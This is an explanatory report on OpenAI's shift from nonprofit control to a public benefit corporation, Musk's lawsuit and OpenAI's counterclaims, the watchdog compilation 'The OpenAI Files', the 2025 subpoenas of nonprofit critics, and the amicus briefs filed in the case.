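# The watchdog campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring and its 2025 subpoenas of nonprofit critics

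## OpenAI's change of structure and the lawsuit over it

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. From 2019 it ran its business through a for-profit company that the charity controlled, and in late 2024 it announced a plan to end that control. Nonprofit groups and former employees campaigned against the change, largely by appealing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund the charity and later started a rival company, was already suing OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its purpose. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI's lawyers used that lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven of the nonprofits. The groups called this intimidation, while OpenAI called it routine fact-finding about who funded them. The restructuring went through in October 2025 on terms the two attorneys general had negotiated,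 and Musk's case reached a verdict in 2026.

### The charity and the company beneath it

OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that works on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They worried that Google, which owned the leading laboratory, DeepMind, would build AGI first and would answer to its shareholders, so they set OpenAI up as a nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, describes a corporation "not organized for the private gain of any person". The certificate irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its charitable purpose and requires that, if it dissolves, any remaining property go to another charity or to a government.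 The young nonprofit also told the US tax authority that it had no plans to enter joint ventures with for-profit firms or develop commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

The nonprofit raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, but by 2019 its leaders thought AGI would cost something like $10 billion, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). They therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money. OpenAI announced it in *OpenAI LP* (2019) and negotiated a cap on each investor's return case by case. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any further return belonged to the nonprofit. According to the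 forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, journalists reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a rate that would double them in about four years.

The nonprofit held shares in this company and also ran it, through a manager entity that it wholly owned. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

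The nonprofit's control mattered more than the cap on profits to people who feared advanced AI. A company that answers to shareholders has a reason to release a model on schedule when its own testers want more time, and to keep racing when a rival is close. A board whose only duty is to a charitable purpose can turn down the revenue. The Charter even commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from former OpenAI employees, law professors and nonprofits, is based on this argument. Its signatories could quote Altman, who had told the US Senate in May 2023 that nonprofit control was among the safeguards that kept OpenAI on its mission.

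In November 2023, six months after that testimony, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff took his side, he was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had legal control, but its hold was rather fragile in practice. *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) reported that investors afterwards told Altman they did not want the nonprofit's board to be able to jeopardise their money again.

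### The two plans

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published its plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its rights in the old company for ordinary shares, hire staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The announcement did not mention the profit cap, but Fortune (2024) said limits on investors' returns were likely to change too.

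Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the restructuring plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He feared that a rich but separate nonprofit would leave the corporation free to become a normal company.

OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was money. Unlike its competitors, it could not offer investors and engineers ordinary shares. Backers in its latest funding rounds had insisted on the right to drop some commitments or take their money back with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. That is a good reason to replace capped interests with stock, but a much weaker reason to remove the nonprofit from control, and Not For Private Gain focused on this difference. OpenAI's only public argument on control was that the existing structure kept the board from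 directly considering the interests of those who financed the mission. Not For Private Gain answered that the board could consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the charitable purpose, but could not favour them at the expense of that purpose.

OpenAI conceded on control on 5 May 2025. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and also become a large shareholder in the public benefit corporation. Ten days later, its lawyers gave details in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. The nonprofit alone would appoint the corporation's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason, and a sale or a change of mission would need its consent. But OpenAI was now explicitly dropping the profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense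 when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, and that everyone would now simply hold stock.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit, through a manager entity it owns | The corporation's board | The corporation's board, which the nonprofit appoints and can remove |
| What the people in charge must put first | The charitable mission | Nothing: they balance mission, shareholders and others | Nothing, unless the corporation's founding document adds a rule |
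| What the nonprofit owns | A capped stake, plus all profit above investors' caps | Ordinary shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion | A large block of ordinary shares, size unannounced |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Cap not mentioned | No cap |

Critics doubted that "control" still meant what it had meant since 2019. In a follow-up letter in May, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that a shareholder who can elect and dismiss directors does not manage the company, and that directors elected by the nonprofit would have the same duty to balance interests as any others. A director who chose profit over mission in a hard case might be doing what the law required, and so might any replacement. OpenAI's lawyers accepted that directors have this duty in their letter to California, which describes three interests that directors "must balance". The signatories wanted the corporation's founding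 document to give the mission priority. The final terms of October 2025 did this only for safety and security decisions, and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, 26 per cent of the shares.

### Why two state officials could block the change

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who misuse its assets, so the state can sue instead. OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a parallel duty because OpenAI holds its charitable assets there.

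Either official could ask a court to stop a transaction that violated the charitable purpose or sold the nonprofit's interests for too little. In practice this power was close to a veto, because few investors would put billions into a structure that a state might sue to undo, and it also let both officials bargain. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published any plan. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. The Delaware Department of Justice says the two offices prompted the May reversal. OpenAI also attributed it to its talks with them and to what it had heard from "civic leaders".

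But their authority covered the nonprofit, and extended to the business only as far as the nonprofit controlled it. The December plan would have removed the development of AGI almost entirely from their oversight, so the critics treated nonprofit control and state oversight as a single issue.

Hardly anyone else could sue. California's law on self-dealing by a charity's directors, for instance, limits the right to sue to the attorney general, the corporation, its members, directors and officers, and "relators", who are private persons authorised by the attorney general. Bonta's office refused Musk that status in the spring of 2025. An advocacy group that held no position at OpenAI and had not donated to it could do little but write to the two officials and hope to persuade them.

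### Musk v. Altman

Musk could cite a donation to OpenAI. He left its board in February 2018, after the other founders had refused him control of a planned for-profit arm, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case that June on the day before a hearing, and filed a broader one in federal court on 5 August. By November the federal suit had grown to 26 claims, xAI had joined as a plaintiff, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was among the defendants.

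The most important claim concerned a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The recipient must then use the property only for that purpose, and the donor may be able to enforce those terms. Musk had given more than $44 million. He argued that the gift was conditional on OpenAI staying a nonprofit, and that Altman and Brockman had known this.

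No contract or deed of gift existed, so the argument relied on old emails. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. This exchange helps Musk, but OpenAI's account of the same month weakens his case. OpenAI says his wealth manager registered a for-profit company for the venture, in which Musk wanted a majority of the equity.

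Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the restructuring until trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused on 4 March 2025, in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A party seeking such an order must normally show that it will probably win, and the judge considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed. She found the antitrust arguments much weaker, with almost no evidence to support them.

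The judge's remarks on what would follow if there was a trust were more useful to OpenAI's critics than the result. She wrote that preventing a breach would then be in the public interest, and that the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" towards Musk. She agreed that serious and irreparable harm occurs when public money, in the form of donors' tax deductions, pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. Because of the public interest, she offered an expedited trial on this claim in the autumn of 2025. All of this was conditional, and she had shown little sympathy for Musk himself. *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that at the hearing she called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires" and remarked on how much money he had given "on a handshake".

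Meyer reported that Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, nonetheless called the ruling "a big win" for Musk, partly because OpenAI's directors might be personally liable if they completed a conversion that a court later found illegal. Dorff took a side the following month by signing the Not For Private Gain letter. The trial slipped to 2026. In January of that year, Gonzalez Rogers sent the trust and fraud claims to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

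### The bid, and OpenAI's counterclaims

While the injunction request was pending, Musk tried to buy the nonprofit's assets. On 10 February 2025 his lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion on behalf of xAI and a group of investors. The board rejected it unanimously four days later. The offer still suggested a price about three times the roughly $30 billion that the press had reported as the nonprofit's planned stake. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) later translated the $30 billion into 9 to 19 per cent of the company. The attorneys general could therefore ask whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. OpenAI replied that a bid for control was irrelevant to a restructuring in which, after May, control would not change hands. In court, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the bid undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

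On 9 April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI in the same lawsuit, alleging unfair competition and interference with its business relationships, according to ABC News' *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk in legal dispute over ChatGPT maker's business ambitions*. In the filing, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a campaign of harassment through press attacks, posts to his 200 million followers, lawsuits, letters to the attorneys general and finally a "sham bid". Some of its evidence on the bid is quite strong. The offer came with no proof of financing, and the investors had not examined OpenAI's books. One of them, Ron Baron, told CNBC that he had committed only $5 million, and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence. OpenAI asked for damages and a court order to make Musk stop.

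These counterclaims gave OpenAI's lawyers an argument for seeking information from third parties. Discovery in a federal case covers whatever is relevant to any party's claim or defence, and it extends to outsiders. Musk's own claims were mostly about what OpenAI's founders had promised him and what they had done since, and an advocacy group would know little about either. The counterclaims put Musk's conduct in dispute as well, including who had joined his campaign, who had paid for it and who was behind the bid. OpenAI had pleaded that some of the bidders "remain unidentified".

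In August 2025 the judge let the counterclaims go ahead. A court filing that month showed that OpenAI was seeking documents from Meta because Musk had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about financing the bid. Meta objected that it had never joined the bid and that OpenAI should ask the companies that had, Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*.

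OpenAI had less public evidence linking Musk to the nonprofits than to Meta. It could point to a conversation between Musk and Zuckerberg, but for the nonprofits it publicly cited only a similarity of views. Its account of the harassment campaign placed Musk's lawyers and fellow investors alongside him, but not advocacy groups. On the day OpenAI filed its counterclaims, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its reply of 15 May, OpenAI told him that powerful detractors, including Musk, had "sponsored a false narrative", and that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Its lawyers did not allege that Musk had paid for the petition.

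### The groups

The campaign against the restructuring was loose, and its members had little in common beyond their objection to it.

- The Midas Project is a small watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises.
- The Tech Oversight Project campaigns in Washington for tighter regulation of large technology companies.
- Encode, which began as a youth organisation, lobbies for AI safety laws and supported Musk's request for an injunction with a court brief of its own.
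- The San Francisco Foundation, which funds charities across the Bay Area, led the coalition that petitioned Bonta.
- Ekō runs international petitions and shareholder campaigns against corporate misconduct.
- The Future of Life Institute works on catastrophic risks from technology, organised the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in AI development, and received early funding from Musk.
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is a group of lawyers who helped to write the Not For Private Gain letters.
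- The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity backed a California bill that aimed to stop OpenAI's conversion.

### Timeline

- **8 December 2015:** OpenAI's founders incorporate it as a Delaware nonprofit.
- **11 March 2019:** OpenAI announces the capped-profit company.
- **November 2023:** The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- **5 August 2024:** Musk files his federal lawsuit.
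- **9 October 2024:** Delaware's attorney general opens her review.
- **27 December 2024:** OpenAI publishes its plan for a public benefit corporation that would run the business.
- **10 February 2025:** Musk's group offers $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets.
- **4 March 2025:** The judge refuses a preliminary injunction.
- **9 April 2025:** OpenAI files its counterclaims, and the nonprofit coalition petitions California's attorney general.
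- **5 May 2025:** OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control.
- **August 2025:** The judge lets the counterclaims proceed.
- **Second half of 2025:** OpenAI subpoenas at least seven nonprofits.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI completes the restructuring.
- **15 January 2026:** The judge sends Musk's main claims to a jury trial, due to start in late April.

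## The OpenAI Files: how the compilation was made and what it says

The critics of the restructuring had almost no power to sue, so they needed evidence that would persuade the attorneys general and the public. There was plenty of it, but it was scattered across lawsuits, company filings, social media posts and years of news stories. On 18 June 2025, six weeks after OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project collected much of it on a website, *The OpenAI Files* (2025).

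### Who made it, and from what

Tyler Johnston, the executive director of The Midas Project, had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month turning it into a report, according to Field's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. The site runs to more than 50 pages and 10,000 words, with charts of OpenAI's original, current and planned structures. The two groups described their accounts of how OpenAI's companies fitted together and what Altman owned as their "best guess". Johnston later discussed his approach on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, including how the tactics of animal rights watchdogs might work on AI companies.

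The sources include corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports. They number more than 200, according to the groups' press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The release also mentions "testimonies from dozens of ex-employees", though these were not necessarily interviews for the project. The three former insiders quoted most prominently on the home page had all spoken elsewhere. The remarks by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who became its chief scientist, come from The Atlantic. Those by Jan Leike, who led its work on keeping AI under human control, come from a post on X.

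Nolan (2025) observed in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that news outlets had already published much of the information. The groups' contribution was to put OpenAI's old promises next to its current plans, with links to the originals. This is useful to an official who has to decide quickly whether a complaint deserves an investigation.

Johnston told Field that he was running an "archival project" and wanted readers to draw their own conclusions. Parts of the site fit that description, but others draw the conclusions for the reader. The introduction calls the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". In the press release, Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and that OpenAI was putting lives at risk. The compilation is best read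 as a one-sided argument against OpenAI, with references.

The groups said they had received no money, direction or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's lawyers sent a man to Johnston's door with a subpoena, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI declined to comment to Field on the compilation and did not answer Nolan, so its account comes from its earlier statements about the same events and from its witnesses in Musk v. Altman.

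### The restructuring

The groups claimed that under the restructuring, OpenAI would remove the cap on investors' profits, and the nonprofit would keep control in name while its board lost authority it needed. They also claimed that investors had brought about these changes by making their money conditional on them.

Nearly all of the evidence is OpenAI's own writing. Under the heading "Then", the site quotes OpenAI's 2019 promise to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". Under "Now", it quotes the December 2024 plan for a corporation that must balance the mission against other interests. This pairing is slightly unfair, because OpenAI had dropped the most contested part of that plan before the site appeared, though the accompanying text does say that the nonprofit was keeping control "in some limited sense".

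In its announcements, OpenAI had already confirmed the facts about the cap and the investors. The groups repeated the Not For Private Gain letters' argument about control, and OpenAI still answered by pointing to the nonprofit's power to dismiss directors.

Johnston went further in the press release, saying that each reader of the report might lose "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled". That is true only if OpenAI becomes profitable enough that its investors would have reached their caps, because the nonprofit's claim on the excess would have paid nothing before then. The groups thought this possible, and quoted OpenAI's expectation that its technology would automate most human labour.

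### Altman's record

The most personal part of the compilation concerns Altman. The journalist Dmitriy Filonov summarised the compilation section by section in an article also called *The OpenAI Files*. According to the watchdogs, colleagues tried to remove Altman at each of the three organisations he had run. Senior employees at his first startup twice asked its board to dismiss him for deceptive and erratic behaviour. Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he ran next, forced him out amid accusations that he was often absent and put his own enrichment first. OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023.

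The watchdogs also accused him of lying repeatedly to OpenAI's directors. In their two examples, he falsely said that the company's lawyers had approved an exemption from a safety process and that one director wanted another removed.

These allegations came from journalists and people who had fallen out with Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said in a May 2024 interview that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now run its competitor Anthropic, had described his tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to a book by the journalist Karen Hao that Nolan cites.

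OpenAI responded with an outside review of Altman's dismissal. After he returned, a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the review found the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. OpenAI used the same passage to respond to Toner's interview, according to a later Fortune (2024) article.

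This clears Altman of less than it seems to, because the list omits statements to the board, and the old board had dismissed him for not being candid with it. The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust without explaining what caused it. OpenAI never released a written report, and six people involved in the inquiry said it seemed designed to limit transparency, according to Techzine.

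### The exit agreements

The best-documented scandal in the compilation concerns the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. In May 2024, just after Sutskever and Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that she had seen the agreement. It barred those who signed from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. In a passage that Willison reproduced on his blog, Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars.

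Altman replied publicly within days, writing that he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so to people who declined to sign. He invited worried former employees to contact him directly.

According to Gizmodo, documents that came out later indicated that some employees had only a week to agree to stay silent or lose their equity, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had reportedly signed the agreement. Gizmodo thought the documents complicated the executives' claims of ignorance. The watchdogs added that Altman had signed documents giving OpenAI the authority to cancel departing employees' equity.

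His signature shows that he could easily have known about the clause. It does not prove that he had read it or knew how his staff were using it, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers draft. His claim of ignorance now depends on his word alone, and the rest of The OpenAI Files argues that his word is unreliable.

OpenAI wrote to current and former employees in May and July 2024 to confirm that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever they had signed, and changed its documents. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* now has sections on non-retaliation and on reporting concerns outside the company. Its main defence, that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, is rather weak, because a threat can keep people quiet for years even if no one carries it out. OpenAI could also apply subtler pressure through tender offers, the company-organised sales that employees relied on because its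 shares did not trade on an exchange. When critics asked whether it could shut people out of these sales, OpenAI repeated that it did not cancel equity. The agreements did not bind everyone who left, however. Cullen O'Keefe, a former employee, said publicly that he was under no such obligation.

Until May 2024, many former employees had a strong financial reason to keep complaints to themselves, so the scarcity of public criticism before then is weak evidence that staff were content. On 4 June, less than three weeks after Piper's article, The New York Times reported that a group of insiders was accusing OpenAI of "a culture of recklessness and secrecy". The watchdogs put the Times article on their home page.

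### Safety

Besides the exit agreements, the watchdogs accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests to meet launch dates, cutting testers' time and resources, and breaking earlier commitments.

OpenAI's critics often cite its July 2023 pledge to devote 20 per cent of the computing resources it then had to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had set up a team for this research, called Superalignment, under Sutskever and Leike. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to thezvi in *OpenAI*, Leike said something similar after resigning. OpenAI later replied in a letter that the pledge was to safety research in general, not to this one team. On that reading, almost any work that OpenAI classed as safety research would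 count towards the 20 per cent, and outsiders could not check the total.

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave the broader complaint some support when she testified at the trial in May 2026. She said that the company had become "more like a product-focused organization", and that it had disbanded both Superalignment and her own team, which prepared for the risks of AGI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she also said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models before release, had evaluated it. Campbell did not think that the model was very dangerous, but she worried that skipping a review when little was at stake might set a precedent for riskier releases. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers,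 she also agreed that the company's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's xAI.

### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI counts a director of the nonprofit as independent if they own no equity in OpenAI. The watchdogs argued that this test is too narrow, because a director can also profit through a stake in a company that does business with OpenAI. They noted that no director had announced a recusal from the vote on the restructuring, which would unlock billions of dollars of new investment.

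They made a similar case about Altman, who had said he had no financial interest in OpenAI. They put his wealth at $1.6 billion and argued that much of it was in OpenAI's partners. Field lists Retro Biosciences, Helion Energy, Reddit, Stripe, Rewind AI and Rain AI among his investments with links to OpenAI. The links range from partnerships and supply contracts to possible takeover talks. Altman has little reason to bend an OpenAI decision in favour of a large company that merely sells it a service, but he has more if a young company needs OpenAI's money. In 2026 he reportedly asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion company that was running short of cash and in which he is one of the largest investors.

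Altman answered this at the trial, testifying that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who had dismissed him, testified that the old board had worried about his failure to disclose potential conflicts. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also questioned Altman about his 2023 Senate testimony. Altman had told senators that he had no equity in OpenAI, but did not mention his indirect interest through another company he had invested in. His answer may have been true of shares he held directly, but it gave senators incomplete information.

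On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating potential conflicts of interest where nonprofits' money goes into startups and other companies. It particularly wanted to know whether such investments inflate the value of companies in which an executive or director has a stake. The letter makes no finding against Altman.

### What the watchdogs asked for

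The groups set out reforms under three headings: responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. They wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps, give its mission legal priority over other interests and accept stronger oversight of its past commitments. According to Filonov's summary, they also wanted continued nonprofit control, more accountable managers and a new investigation of Altman.

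Filonov found these demands fairly obvious and doubted that anyone would force OpenAI to meet them. He was too pessimistic about the first group, since the attorneys general later secured part of what the watchdogs wanted for the mission, though not the caps. The proposals on leadership were harder to enforce, because a new inquiry into Altman would have needed the support of a board on which he sat. The groups wrote that OpenAI "could one day meet those standards" if it made serious changes.

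### The allegations under oath

When the watchdogs published, their case about Altman's honesty relied on press reports, some with anonymous sources. Musk's lawsuit later produced sworn testimony about the same events. Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025, and in May 2026 the jury heard from him, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Journalists had already reported most of their accounts, so the main difference was that the witnesses now spoke under oath and were subject to cross-examination.

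Murati's first-hand testimony supports the claim about the lawyers and the safety review. In a recorded deposition, she testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

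But her testimony also shows that the watchdogs were wrong to use the episode as an example of Altman lying to board members, because he made the statement to Murati, who was an executive. She also testified that she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. The Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo nonetheless asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released the model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* gives a third version, in which McCauley connects the false claim to a launch in India. Campbell's testimony suggests that the Indian launch was a separate lapse involving Microsoft. People introduce errors like these when they retell a story, and a compilation of press reports repeats them.

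McCauley supported the other example, in which Altman told a fellow director that she wanted Toner off the board. She testified that the claim was untrue, TechCrunch reported. She would know what she wanted, though not necessarily what Altman told someone else. Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever said in his deposition that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had at one point supported it.

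Sworn evidence gave little support to the claim that Y Combinator forced Altman out. Sutskever had made the same claim in a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asks for his source, and he names Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Lightcap. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. At trial, Molo raised complaints from companies where Altman had worked earlier, but a lawyer's questions are not evidence. The claim may well be true, but it still depends on press reports and hearsay.

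Eddy also asked Sutskever about two sentences from a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article on Altman's dismissal. Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for a board less friendly to Altman. He denied expecting employees to cheer when Altman left, and said he had not expected strong feelings either way.

### How much the pattern proves

Any one of these episodes might be a misunderstanding, so the watchdogs' argument relies on how many there are. The four witnesses against Altman would be much more convincing if they had reached their views separately, but they had influenced each other. Sutskever's memo opened with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most or perhaps all of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not spoken to several of the people it named as witnesses. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had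 strengthened the board's own, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever told Eddy that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he said that he had not since learned facts that changed his view.

But some of the evidence is independent of the memo. In 2017, during the founders' negotiations over a for-profit arm, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they had not trusted his judgement and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" In September 2022, more than a year before Altman's dismissal, Murati wrote down a list of complaints about his management and apparently shared it with him. Sutskever said from his own experience that Altman had told him and another colleague conflicting things about how the company would run. McCauley confirmed that Altman had not informed the board of the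 decision to launch ChatGPT.

The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing AI company. OpenAI's lawyers asked about Toner and Anthropic, and Sutskever recalled that after Altman's dismissal the directors had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Toner was the most supportive. Sutskever also has his own AI company, but if anything he had a financial reason to be kind to Altman, because he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

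Much of this testimony has a milder reading. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times) quotes Murati's complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". A manager who dislikes conflict might do this to keep everyone happy, without planning to deceive them. TechCrunch describes the executives' 2023 complaints as being about a "conflict-averse management style", and Murati called her own criticism "completely management related". This reading fits Sutskever's story about conflicting plans for the company much better than it fits the safety review, because Altman could have checked what the lawyers had decided.

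The watchdogs' selection of quotations leaves out some of this ambiguity. On their home page, they quote Murati as saying that she did not "feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Sutskever as saying that Altman should not have his finger on the button. They do not mention there that both helped to bring Altman back by signing the staff letter demanding his return, or that Murati's name came first. The two may not have changed their minds about him. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction, Fortune (2026) reported, and Murati said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

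Altman rejected the former colleagues' accounts. He told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, and attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whom to believe.

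## The court briefs by former employees and by Encode

Before The OpenAI Files appeared, two groups of critics that were not parties to Musk v. Altman asked to file amicus briefs in the case. Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI safety laws, asked in December 2024, and twelve former OpenAI employees asked in April 2025. The judge accepted Encode's brief but refused the employees'.

### What an amicus brief can do

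An amicus curiae, Latin for "friend of the court", is an outsider who offers a judge arguments or information that might help decide a case. An amicus cannot add claims, demand documents, call witnesses or appeal, and the judge can ignore the brief. But a brief costs far less than a lawsuit, and an amicus can use it to raise interests that neither side is defending.

In a federal trial court, an outsider normally needs the judge's permission, called leave to file, to submit an amicus brief. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) cited earlier decisions on granting leave, including one by Gonzalez Rogers. According to those decisions, the judge has broad discretion, courts are generally liberal in using it, and an amicus is particularly useful when a case affects the public.

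A judge may still refuse a brief that merely repeats one side's arguments or addresses a question the court is not deciding at the time. New facts are a particular problem because the other side's lawyers cannot cross-examine a brief as they can a witness testifying under oath.

### Encode's case for the public interest

Encode filed its brief on 27 December 2024, within a day of OpenAI publishing its restructuring plan. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Law360 lists a written opposition from Microsoft among the court documents.

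Musk had asked for four orders, including two based on antitrust law. Encode supported only the order that would stop the restructuring until trial. It addressed only one of the questions the judge had to consider, whether that order would serve the public interest.

Encode began by arguing that the public has a strong interest in safe AI. It quoted a statement, signed by Altman among others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also cited a 2023 Pew survey in which 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

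Encode's legal argument was about whom OpenAI's directors serve. Under Delaware case law, the people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its purpose, and OpenAI had described its primary duty as being to humanity. The directors of a public benefit corporation need only balance the public benefit against other interests, and under Delaware's statute the public-benefit rules do not give them a duty to any member of the public who stands to benefit. Under the December plan, the directors in charge of OpenAI's technology would therefore no longer owe humanity a legal duty. This was Encode's best argument because it relied on the wording of a statute rather than on predictions about AI.

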